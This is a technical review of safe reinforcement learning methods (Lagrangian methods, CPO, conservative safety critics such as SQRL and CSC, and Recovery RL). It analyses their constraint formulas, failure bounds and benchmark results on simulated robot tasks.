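| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.565 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 1.005 | 0.552 |

Both Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it, so CPO ranks last of the three under their rule. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

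The Lagrangian methods' low average cost rate comes partly from policies that are safe because they barely do the task. In the Doggo column, their returns were 0.0 and 0.054, although plain PPO and TRPO both taught this four-legged robot to walk to its goals. A robot that stays in place has few chances to enter a hazard. The same problem appears on the harder levels, where PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.354 on level 1 and 0.126 on level 2.

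### How CPO works, and why it missed the limit

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same kind of policy update. Their agents (a point mass, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid) had to either run in a circle without leaving a safe zone or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task, while the Lagrangian method kept overcorrecting or undercorrecting. The Lagrangian method's cost for the ant rose sharply around iteration 350, when the ant had learned to run and the multiplier had not yet adjusted. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but substantially reduced its return.

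CPO replaces the real problem, at each update, with a simpler one that it can solve quickly:

maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½·x·H·x ≤ δ

Here x is the change to the network's parameters, g and b are the estimated directions in which return and cost increase fastest, and c is the current average cost minus the limit. H describes how strongly a parameter change alters the action probabilities, and δ limits that alteration. CPO solves for the best x, then shortens the step if the estimated cost of the new policy is still too high. If no permitted step satisfies the cost condition, CPO leaves the reward out of that update and takes the step that should reduce the cost most.

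This works as long as the estimates are accurate. Suppose the limit is 25 and the current policy has a cost of 23. More reward usually means more risk, so CPO tends to pick a step with a predicted cost of exactly 25. The prediction assumes that the robot will keep visiting roughly the same places. If the new policy takes it into a more crowded part of the floor, the cost may turn out to be 32. CPO then has to lower the cost, after which it goes back to picking steps with a predicted cost at the limit, and it violates the limit whenever the prediction is too low.

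Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's poor performance to such approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the 2017 tasks. The way each method sets its penalty may also matter. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its multiplier while the cost is too high, so it eventually compensates for a persistent error. CPO recalculates its penalty at every update and so repeats the error.

Leaving out the failure predictor may also have contributed to the gap, since Achiam and colleagues had found that the predictor compensated for almost all of CPO's approximation errors. But CPO had nearly satisfied the constraint without it, so the omission probably isn't the whole explanation.

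Later results fit the view that the tasks were harder. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists the final costs on Safety-Gymnasium after 10 million steps, again with a limit of 25. CPO was below the limit on all six Velocity tasks and above it on all eight Goal and Button tasks, where its cost averaged 40. The Lagrangian methods did better than CPO on those eight tasks, but by a smaller margin than in 2019. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 29 and met the limit on two of them, and PPO-Lagrangian averaged 33 and met it on three. It is therefore fair to say that Lagrangian methods reliably enforced the limit in the 2019 experiments, but not in these.

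### Why a multiplier overshoots

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why the multiplier's delayed reaction can make the cost swing repeatedly. The multiplier adds up past excess cost, so it grows for as long as the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the cost gets back down to it. The penalty is then too large, and the cost keeps falling. Below the limit, the multiplier shrinks until it is too small to hold the cost down, and the cost rises again. On a Button task with Doggo and a limit of 200, the cost oscillated like this throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

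Proofs that Lagrangian methods eventually reach a safe policy do not rule out violations during training. The proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. Their remedy, PID control, is the basis of PPO-PID.

Methods without a Lagrangian multiplier can also be slow to reduce cost. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) finds that on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian is delayed while its multiplier rises, and P3O, which has no multiplier, reduces cost slowly because its penalty is too weak when the initial cost is far above the limit.

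Exceeding the limit early on can make a method look good temporarily. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* compares its method with a Lagrangian-style one on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over 10 runs. The Lagrangian-style method lost less reward at first, while it was over the limit, but by the end it had lost a total of 94 units relative to the best safe policy, compared with 57 for the new method.

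### CRAX in 2026

Tomilin and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison on CRAX. They trained plain PPO and seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels, with ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. At a cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, a run of that length can accumulate 12.5 million units of cost and still satisfy the constraint on average.

In the next table, a win means the highest return among the methods whose final cost was below 25.

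| Method | Wins out of 24 | Share of the 24 cases with a final cost below 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of 24 cases, more than any other method, but it had the highest return among safe methods in only two. On level 2 of the Goal task, it had a return of 17 and a cost of 7, far below the limit of 25. FOCOPS had a return of 73 there with a cost just under the limit. Plain PPO, which has no cost constraint, had a return of only 30, so the best safe methods were far ahead of PPO-Lagrangian for reasons other than accepting higher costs.

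Both columns can mislead. A strict cost cut-off of 25 turns small differences into failures. PPO-Lagrangian's only miss was a cost of 25.3, and all seven of P3O's misses were between 25.2 and 29. A method can also pass by doing nothing. On the hardest level of Lift, the task with the six-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and counts as safe. P3O won that case with a return of 0.1, while plain PPO had a return of 15.6 at more than five times the allowed cost.

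The final scores also leave out violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues report these as cumulative overshoot on level 1 for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS. No method ever exceeded the limit on the Height and Pathway tasks, where even plain PPO ends up below it. P3O, the method with the most wins, had the largest overshoot on all of the other six tasks except Circle. It also learned fastest. Its area under the reward curve, relative to the best final return on each task, averaged 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID.

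Final cost and cost during training differ most on the Velocity task with the humanoid. All four methods finished below the cost limit of 25, with P3O at about 19 and PPO-Lagrangian at 12, so all four would look safe in a table of final costs. But every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit during training, and P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. Episodes in this task last up to 2,000 steps, so a run has at least 250,000 episodes, and an average excess of 25 or more adds up to over 6 million units of cost above the limit.

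FOCOPS avoided this mainly because it did not learn to run, with a final return of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-PID is designed to reduce overshoot, and it overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit, although many of their final results look similar.

CRAX reports less about SAC, the algorithm most safety critics build on. SAC-Lagrangian finished within the limit on all four tasks where Tomilin and colleagues tried it. Its return on the Height task was 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian, but PPO-Lagrangian did better on Goal and on Velocity with the ant. CRAX does not report overshoot for SAC-Lagrangian, so the results do not show whether it was safer during training.

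All these scores come from tasks in which cost mostly builds up over many steps. Constrained methods can do much worse when the only cost is a fall that ends the episode. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested two such methods from OmniSafe with a budget of 0.05 falls per episode and the same network, rewards and number of steps as its own method. Where its own method's safety interventions were needed, neither OmniSafe method found a policy that met the budget. Falls this rare also provide little information for updating a multiplier. A policy exactly at the limit falls once in 20 episodes on average, and if falls are independent, about a third of all batches of 20 episodes contain no falls. After such a batch, the multiplier decreases even though the policy is no safer.

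## How do conservative safety critics work, and what did their first experiments find?

CSC trains a critic to overestimate danger and uses it both to penalise the policy and to reject individual actions. In its first experiments, in 2020, CSC had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods. With the settings used in those experiments, its formal bound on the failure probability is far above 1, so the evidence for CSC comes from the experiments. SQRL, which another group developed at about the same time, does not deliberately overestimate danger.

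### SQRL's two phases

SQRL separates learning what is dangerous from learning the target task. During pre-training, the robot practises an easier task where failures are acceptable, for example in a simulator or while a person stands by. During fine-tuning, it learns the target task with the critic already in place.

Pre-training alternates between two ways of collecting data. In the first, SAC explores without a filter and improves the policy. In the second, the agent runs a few episodes with the filter on, and the critic learns only from a small store of these episodes. During filtered episodes, the agent prefers actions with a critic value just below the danger threshold ε, because they are the most informative about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

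To train the critic to estimate an action's danger, Srinivasan and colleagues draw the next action in the recursion from the unfiltered policy. Their theory calls for the filter to check that action too, but early in training the critic rates almost every action as dangerous, so the filter would reject most of the safe ones.

In fine-tuning, the agent draws several candidate actions, discards those with a critic value above the threshold and chooses among the rest according to their probability under the policy. If none are left, it takes the candidate with the lowest critic value. These fallback actions usually steadied the robot, which prevented a failure but limited the reward for the rest of the episode. A multiplier also penalises the policy for proposing dangerous actions, so that the agent relies less on this filter.

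The default settings were a threshold of 0.1 and a danger discount of 0.7. An action certain to lead to a fall in six steps has a value of 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118, so the filter rejects it, but an action certain to lead to a fall in seven steps has a value of 0.082 and passes. The filter therefore works only if the robot can still avoid a fall that is about six steps away. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both numbers during pre-training because tuning them on the target task would have caused failures.

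They also prove that every policy during fine-tuning keeps its discounted failure probability within ε, under four assumptions. The critic must be exact, and a safe action must always exist. Any action that can lead directly to a failure must do so with a probability above ε. Finally, the pre-training data must cover every state and action that occurs in fine-tuning. They make these assumptions only for the proof. The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy when the target task requires a robot to run faster than it did in pre-training.

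### Fall rates with SQRL

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In "drunk spider", an agent with noisy movements can reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safer route. In the second task, a small four-legged robot called Minitaur first learns to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then must reach 0.4 without falling. In the third, a five-fingered hand learns to rotate a cube by 90 degrees and then by 135 degrees. Dropping the cube counts as a failure.

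They compared SQRL with five methods, all of which had the same two phases:

- SAC without a safety critic
- a version of SAC with ten critics, which relies on a cautious combination of their estimates
- a method that optimises the predicted worst case
- CPO
- a risk-sensitive method that uses a safety critic's estimate as a penalty, with a multiplier

With SQRL, the spider fell in 1% of cases during fine-tuning, and Minitaur fell in about 5%. Minitaur fell about three times as often with plain SAC. On the cube task, SQRL had the fewest drops of all the methods, but SAC rotated the cube better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to SQRL's policy being too cautious.

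If the 5% fall rate is a share of episodes, the robot fell at least 50 times during fine-tuning, which lasted 500,000 steps with at most 500 steps per Minitaur episode, or at least 1,000 episodes. The robot had already trained for another 500,000 steps in pre-training, and the fine-tuning counts exclude any falls there. Excluding them is reasonable if those falls do no harm, but it makes SQRL's figures hard to compare with those of a method that has no pre-training phase.

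The threshold also controlled how much risk the spider took. With ε = 0.05, it took the long way round the lava, and with ε = 0.2 it crossed between the pits. Both behaviours were consistent over several trials.

### How CSC raises its estimates

CSC has no pre-training phase, so it starts on the real task with an untrained critic that can underestimate or overestimate cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that underestimating cost leads an agent to explore dangerous regions too much, while overestimating it there keeps the agent away. Overestimates also spread less, because the policy tends to avoid actions with high estimated costs.

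CSC produces overestimates by adding a term to the critic's training loss:

loss = α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current policy's actions) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²

The target is the value that the critic's recursion gives for a recorded step, and the squared term pulls each estimate towards it. The first term, with weight α, pushes the critic's estimates down for recorded actions and up for actions the current policy would take. Bharadhwaj and colleagues took this term from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed set of data that aims to underestimate reward. They reversed the term's sign so that the critic would overestimate danger.

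If the critic is a simple list of values instead of a neural network, the loss has an exact solution. The estimate for each action becomes

target + α · (p/b − 1)

where p is the probability that the current policy takes the action and b is the action's share of the recorded data for that state. Suppose a legged robot can either step or hop, and α is 0.05.

| | Step | Hop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of recorded actions (b) | 80% | 20% |
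| Probability under the current policy (p) | 60% | 40% |
| Target | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Estimate after adding the term | 0.0875 | 0.35 |

The estimate for hopping rises because the policy now hops more often. The estimate for stepping falls, even though stepping is no safer. Averaged over what the policy does, the estimated danger rises from 0.18 to 0.1925. CSC therefore overestimates danger on average but not for every action, even though its filter checks each action separately. If the policy matches the recorded data, p/b is 1 and there is no overestimate. This makes some sense, because caution matters most when the policy moves towards actions the critic has little data on.

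Bharadhwaj and colleagues used α = 0.5, which would make the shifts in the table ten times as large. They also tried 0.05 and 5 and found nearly the same performance. This is surprising if the overestimate is what makes CSC safe, since its weight varied by a factor of 100. They capped the critic's values at 1, which limits the effect of a large α and may explain the result. Much of the benefit may also come from filtering actions at all, whether or not the critic overestimates.

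A neural network also cannot raise one estimate without affecting others. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) object that CSC inflates its estimates over large regions, making dangerous actions harder to distinguish from merely unfamiliar ones.

### Penalising the policy

After each batch of episodes, CSC updates the policy with a limit δ on how far its action probabilities may move, as in TRPO. It uses two advantages. The reward advantage of an action is how much more return it promises than the policy's average action in the same state, and the cost advantage is how much more dangerous it is. The update maximises

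reward advantage − λ · (F + A/(1 − γ) − χ)

F is the share of episodes in the latest batch that ended in failure, and χ is the allowed failure probability. A is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, as estimated by the overestimating critic. The sum F + A/(1 − γ) is a prediction of the new policy's failure probability. The multiplier λ has to rise while this prediction is above χ. (The update rule printed in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign, which is presumably a misprint.)

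CSC used γ = 0.99, so the formula multiplies A by 100. Suppose 2% of recent episodes failed and the critic's estimate of danger is 0.0003 higher on average for the new policy's actions. The predicted failure probability is then 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, which exceeds a limit of χ = 0.03. An error of 0.0003 in the critic's average is therefore enough to use up the whole limit or to hide a violation of the same size.

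If an update would change the policy too much, CSC shrinks it in up to 20 steps and discards it if it is still too large. CPO starts from almost the same constraint, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that their version, which doesn't use CPO's linear approximation, handles a binary failure signal better.

### The threshold and the 100 samples

Before the robot carries out an action, CSC compares its critic value with a threshold that depends on recent failures:

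ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − F)

With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, this gives:

| Failure rate in the previous batch (F) | Danger threshold (ε) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.0002 |

The factor 1 − γ comes from the policy constraint. If every action's critic value is at most ε, dividing that value by 1 − γ and adding F gives a predicted failure probability of at most χ.

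Even the highest of these thresholds is very strict. With a discount of 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 500 steps still has a value of 0.0066, more than 20 times the threshold. SQRL's default threshold of 0.1 is over 300 times as high. A critic would have to be very accurate to distinguish values of 0.0002 from 0.0004, particularly early in training.

When F is above χ, the threshold is negative, and an accurate critic would reject everything because no probability is below zero. With χ = 0.03, a single failure in a batch of 33 or fewer episodes is enough to cause this. The first batch starts with a threshold of 0 because the algorithm initially sets F equal to χ.

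When CSC rejects an action, it draws another from the policy, up to 100 times. If none passes, the robot carries out the one with the lowest critic value. With a negative threshold, the robot therefore still acts, taking the action that looks safest among the 100 samples.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe this step in two ways. In their pseudocode, the robot takes the first action that passes. In their account of the practical version, CSC draws 100 actions and takes the lowest-valued one that passes. If it always draws all 100, the threshold has no effect, because CSC takes the lowest-valued action whether or not it passes. The two versions differ only when some actions pass, which is rare at thresholds of 0 or below. In early training, when failures are most frequent, CSC probably behaved much like a rule that always picks the safest-looking of 100 samples.

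### What the failure bound gives

The main theoretical result, Theorem 1, limits the failure probability of the policy after every update. With high probability,

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·m/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in F, which shrinks as the batch grows. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The last term is the same as in CPO's bound, where m is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state.

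Bharadhwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. If m is 0.1, meaning that in the worst state the new policy is 10 percentage points more likely to fail (leaving the discount aside), the last term is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140

Any probability is at most 1, so a bound of about 140 gives no information. For the bound to be informative, the overestimate Δ would have to cancel nearly all of it, which requires Δ/(1 − γ) to be about 140 and Δ to be about 1.4. But if the critic's values lie between 0 and 1, its estimate of the cost advantage is at most 1. The true average is at least −0.1 when m is 0.1, so the difference between the two is at most 1.1, which is too small to cancel the last term.

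Bharadhwaj and colleagues present the overestimate as the solution. Since m depends on the new policy, they cannot calculate it before the update, so they use its largest possible value, 2. They then show that the failure probability stays below χ if

Δ > 2·√(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)·ζ

and argue that a large enough α will achieve this. At their own settings, the first term on the right is 28. A critic with values between 0 and 1 cannot overestimate an advantage by more than 2, whatever the value of α.

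They warn against raising α too far. If the critic overestimates heavily, hardly any action passes the filter, and an algorithm that kept resampling until one did would never finish, so they stop after 100 draws. They concede that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate, but maintain that it holds for most of the run. Given the numbers above, the low failure rates later in training are an experimental finding and do not follow from the theorem.

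Smaller policy updates would not make the bound useful in practice. With m = 0.1, δ would have to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ to bring the last term down to 0.05, nearly 8 million times smaller than the value used. Achiam and colleagues had already noted that updates that strictly follow such bounds may be very small when γ is close to 1. Smaller updates also keep the policy closer to the data from its predecessor, which reduces the overestimate that is supposed to cancel the last term.

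*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee than CSC but makes more assumptions. Its agent starts with a fallback policy. At each step, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. If the sum reaches the cost limit, the fallback policy takes over immediately. With high probability, every training episode then satisfies the limit, provided that several assumptions hold, including that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. CSC needs no fallback policy, but if every action it samples looks dangerous, it must still choose one of them.

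### Total failures and speed of learning

Even if each policy's failure probability is bounded, failures can still accumulate. At a constant χ of 0.03, 10,000 episodes may contain 300 failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore also consider a limit that shrinks during training in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the updates and each update follows one episode. They prove that the total number of failures then grows no faster than √(|S|·|A|·T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T is the number of steps.

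For example, a limit of 0.3/√t starts looser than a constant limit of 0.03 but soon becomes stricter. The table shows how many failures each limit allows, ignoring the other terms of the bound.

| Episodes | Constant limit of 0.03 | Limit of 0.3/√t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 | about 6 |
| 10,000 | 300 | about 60 |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that CSC converges quickly to a policy that never fails. Their proof again assumes that the overestimate cancels the last term of Theorem 1. It also depends on the number of states and actions, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions and controls. They kept χ fixed within each experimental run, so they did not test this result.

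Another theorem, on the speed of learning, limits how far the policy's return can be below the best possible one. The constraint adds a term to this limit that is proportional to

K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4·√(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ)²

At the experimental settings, the right-hand side of the formula is about 5,600. Tightening the limit χ from 0.05 to 0 raises it by only 0.05, so the formula cannot explain a noticeable slowdown under stricter limits. The right-hand side also includes the sum of all the multipliers used in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that this sum stays bounded because the multiplier λ falls at every update. But a multiplier that enforces a limit must rise when predicted failures exceed that limit. The resulting larger penalty is a more likely reason for slow learning.

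### Five robot tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested conservative safety critics (CSC) on five simulated tasks with 500-step episodes. The agent received only the task reward and a signal when a failure occurred.

| Task | What counts as a failure |
| --- | --- |
| A point robot drives to a goal among traps | 25 steps in traps |
| A car drives to a goal among traps | 25 steps in traps |
| A Panda robot arm pushes an upright block | the block topples |
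| A Panda robot arm pushes a block to a goal | the block's centre leaves a 15 × 35 cm area |
| A Laikago four-legged robot walks | the robot falls |

The car task is adapted from Safety Gym, which uses 25 as a limit on average cost. In the adapted version, the episode ends in failure on the car's 25th step in a trap, so a car that spends 24 steps in traps in every episode has no failures.

The Laikago task was so difficult that every method started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing. The robot then had to learn to walk without losing its balance.

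The experiments compared CSC with CPO, plain TRPO (which ignores safety), TRPO with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and an ensemble of 20 safety critics. The ensemble is the most similar to CSC, but it measures uncertainty by how much its critics disagree, whereas CSC deliberately overestimates danger.

Using TRPO did not handicap the unconstrained method. In a separate comparison on the point task, TRPO learned slightly faster than SAC and had slightly fewer failures, even though SAC reuses old data.

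Averaged over four seeds, CSC had considerably fewer failures per episode than the other methods, with comparable or better reward. It cut the failure rate by up to 50% relative to earlier methods. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures eventually, but CSC did so much earlier. Its advantage is therefore mainly early in training and would not show up in a comparison of final policies.

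For this reason, the cumulative counts in the paper's appendix are the most relevant evidence. They cover all five tasks, while the main text shows four, but they appear only as curves, with no totals in the text. The main text's comparison also lists χ as 0.03, while the appendix lists it as 0.05.

A percentage reduction in total failures also depends on how many episodes are counted. Suppose one method fails in 10% of its first 500 episodes, another fails in 20% of its first 1,000, and both fail in 1% of episodes after that. After 1,000 episodes, the totals are 55 and 200, a reduction of 73%. After 10,000 episodes, they are 145 and 290, a reduction of 50%, although the first method still has 145 fewer failures, the same difference as after 1,000.

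Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran two further tests on the car task. In one, they gave every method 1,000 recorded steps before training, only two episodes' worth, with each step labelled by whether the car was in a trap. All the methods had fewer failures than before, especially CSC. In the other test, the critic learned from every step in a trap instead of only from the final failure. This makes the problem easier because the agent has a warning before its 25 steps run out. CSC again had fewer failures than the other methods.

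### Stricter limits

In another set of runs, also with four seeds, Bharadhwaj and colleagues varied the limit χ. A stricter limit reduced the average number of failures in every task but slowed learning. After about 500 episodes, failures generally fell below the limit.

Quite a few failures remained even with χ = 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training.

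With χ = 0, the threshold is −0.01 × F, which is 0 after a batch without failures and negative after any other. Almost no action can pass, so the robot nearly always takes the action with the lowest estimated risk among CSC's 100 samples. It still fails, because the critic's estimates are sometimes wrong and all 100 samples may be dangerous.

### Missing comparisons

The main comparison includes neither PPO-Lagrangian nor a shield. Bharadhwaj and colleagues left out methods that need a safe default policy, knowledge of the unsafe states or a function that checks whether a state is safe. This is a good reason to leave out shields, which need a model of the environment, but it does not apply to PPO-Lagrangian, which could have used the failure signal as its cost and χ as its limit.

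CPO is a poor substitute for PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline. On Safety Gym, CPO exceeded the cost limit by much more than the Lagrangian methods did, so a method that beats CPO may still do worse than them. But PPO-Lagrangian might have done badly on these tasks too, because rare failures that end the episode provide little information for adjusting its multiplier.

The experiments also do not test the parts of CSC separately. A version with α = 0 would show whether the overestimate helps, and a version without the filter would show how much the multiplier achieves alone. The comparison with the ensemble is the closest to such a test because the ensemble also uses safety critics, but it trains them differently and uses a different number of them.

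## How does Recovery RL work, and what did its first experiments find?

Recovery RL's main policy, called the task policy, is trained only to maximize reward, while the recovery policy handles safety. In its first simulated experiments, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to failures was 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best method. But Recovery RL had learned from failures that its designers recorded beforehand, which the ratio doesn't count.

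### Learning from recorded failures

Unlike CSC, Recovery RL starts from recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and a label that marks violations. The recordings should include many kinds of failure but don't have to include any success at the task. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the robot gripper tasks, they guided the gripper towards a block and added noise to its movements once it was close, so that it would often knock something over.

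The safety critic learns from these transitions with the same recursion as SQRL's critic. Recovery RL trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher estimate, which is a mild form of the overestimation in CSC.

The recovery policy has a model-free and a model-based version, and both also learn from the recordings. The model-free version is a neural network that outputs one action for each state and is trained to choose the action with the lowest critic value. Thananjeyan and colleagues left out the random exploration that SAC encourages because they did not want this policy to explore widely.

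The model-based version learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and plans with these predictions. It draws 400 sequences of 5 to 15 actions, depending on the task, and adds up the critic values along each predicted path. It keeps the 40 sequences with the lowest totals, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this for five rounds. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again at the next step. If the agent sees only camera images, the model predicts a compressed code for the next image.

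### When recovery starts

At every step, the task policy proposes an action. If the action's critic value is at most the danger threshold ε, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the recovery policy's action.

For the simplest navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a danger discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. If an agent is certain to hit an obstacle in k steps, its action has a critic value of 0.8^k.

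| Steps until the collision | Critic value | Policy in control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.21 | task |
| 6 | 0.26 | task |
| 5 | 0.33 | recovery |
| 4 | 0.41 | recovery |

Recovery therefore starts five steps ahead. By the same calculation, the settings for the other tasks give margins of two to eight steps. If the danger discount is too high, the critic rates so many states as dangerous that it hardly separates safe states from unsafe ones.

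Critic values also depend on how soon a failure comes, so a threshold of 0.3 does not limit the probability of failure to 30%. For example, an action with a 37% chance of a collision on the next step passes if there is no later danger, because 0.8 × 0.37 is just under 0.3.

The critic also evaluates the task and recovery policies together, since the task policy never acts without the filter, whereas the five-step margin assumes that nothing will prevent the collision. Suppose the recovery policy can always turn the agent around two steps before an obstacle, but no later. Moving from three steps away to two is then harmless, so an accurate critic would give it a value of 0, and recovery would start at two steps instead of five. As the recovery policy improves, an accurate critic lets the agent get closer to danger, which gives the task policy more freedom but leaves less room for error.

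### Training the task policy on its own proposals

Suppose the task policy in a maze proposes moving right, into a wall, and the recovery policy moves the agent left instead. Recovery RL saves this step in two forms. The safety critic and the recovery policy learn from the action the agent took, which was left. The task policy learns from the same outcome, but with the action recorded as right, the move it proposed.

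Without this relabelling, the task policy would learn only what happens when the agent moves left. Its estimate for moving right would stay as optimistic as before, so it might keep proposing that move. With relabelling, it learns that proposing right at this spot takes the agent away from the goal.

Thananjeyan and colleagues describe the effect on their project page. Early in training, the task policy has learned nothing about the walls and keeps steering the agent straight toward the goal, so the agent bounces back and forth. Later the agent reaches the goal with occasional interventions, and by the end it does so with almost none. When they switched off relabelling in a gripper task, the agent rarely succeeded.

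Later papers disagree about which action to train on. *SafeExplorer* accepts relabelling for algorithms such as SAC, which can learn from other policies' data, but finds that it biases updates like PPO's. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action when a shield is used. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) and *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) train even the task policy on the executed action, and both report fewer failures and mostly better task performance than without recovery. *Failure-Aware RL* starts with a task policy already trained on demonstrations, and *SEVI* supplies 50 successful demonstrations, so relabelling may matter less when the task policy has good examples to follow.

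Thananjeyan and colleagues treat the interventions as part of the environment, so when the task policy chooses a dangerous action, that action has the effect of the recovery action. The usual theory for algorithms such as SAC would apply if this altered environment stayed the same, but it changes throughout training because the critic and the recovery policy continue to learn. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

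Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, prove such guarantees for a related method in environments with a finite number of states. Their filter uses the probability of ever failing if a backup policy takes over from the next step. Future failures are not discounted, so a collision that the backup policy cannot avoid counts in full, however far in the future it is. The per-step thresholds must add up to no more than the risk allowed for the whole episode. For a total risk of 0.3 over 100 steps, each step could have a threshold of 0.003, a hundredth of the value in the navigation example. The guarantee also requires correct estimates of these probabilities, which a critic learned from limited data may not provide.

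### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks with ten seeds each, and on a surgical robot with three runs per method.

| Task | What counts as a failure | Recorded transitions | Of these, with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation 1 | hitting an obstacle or the boundary | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | hitting an obstacle or the boundary | 8,000 | 778 |
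| Maze | hitting a wall | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Image Maze (camera images only) | hitting a wall | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Object Extraction | tilting any block by 15 degrees or more | 20,000 | 363 |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | tilting a block or touching a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Obstacle avoidance on the surgical robot | touching an obstacle | 6,000 | 649 |

In Object Extraction, a gripper has to lift a red block from among other blocks without toppling any of them. The agent learned to nudge the red block away from its neighbours before grasping it. All methods also received 1,000 transitions from successful demonstrations of this task.

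In simulation, the comparison included plain SAC, which ignores safety, and five safety methods:

- Lagrangian relaxation penalises the policy when the critic's estimate is above the threshold, with an automatically adjusted multiplier.
- SQRL adds its filter to this penalty.
- RSPO uses the same penalty but lowers the multiplier to zero on a fixed schedule.
- RCPO subtracts the critic's estimate, times a multiplier, from the reward.
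- The reward penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each failure and needs no critic.

The first four used the same pre-trained critic as Recovery RL, and all methods used SAC. Sharing the critic largely rules out the recorded data or better warnings as the reason for Recovery RL's lead over those four, so the comparison mainly tests how each method responds to a warning. In these experiments, handing control to a second policy worked better than adding a penalty or rejecting actions.

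The isolation is incomplete, though. Recovery RL uses the recordings for both the critic and the recovery policy, whereas the other four methods use them only for the critic. The critics are also identical only at the start, because they continue to learn from each agent's own experience. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the danger discount and threshold that suited Recovery RL and gave the same values to the other methods, although they tuned those methods' multipliers separately.

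The results also provide little evidence about the Lagrangian methods used on Safety Gym. In these experiments, Lagrangian relaxation itself uses a safety critic, because its multiplier responds to the critic's estimate instead of average cost. The comparison did not include CSC or a method like PPO-Lagrangian, which uses neither a critic to predict failures nor recorded data. The reward penalty comes closest to a method without a critic, but its weight is fixed.

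### Successes and failures

The main measure was the ratio

(successes + 1) / (failures + 1)

with both counts starting at the first episode of training on the task. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. The best version of Recovery RL had the highest ratio on every task, between 2 and 20 times that of the next best method.

When failures are rare, the ratio is very sensitive to each one. An agent with 300 successes scores 301 with no failures, about 150 with one, and about 75 with three. A fourfold lead can therefore mean a difference of three failures or of several hundred. This affects the two simplest navigation tasks most, because Recovery RL had almost no failures there.

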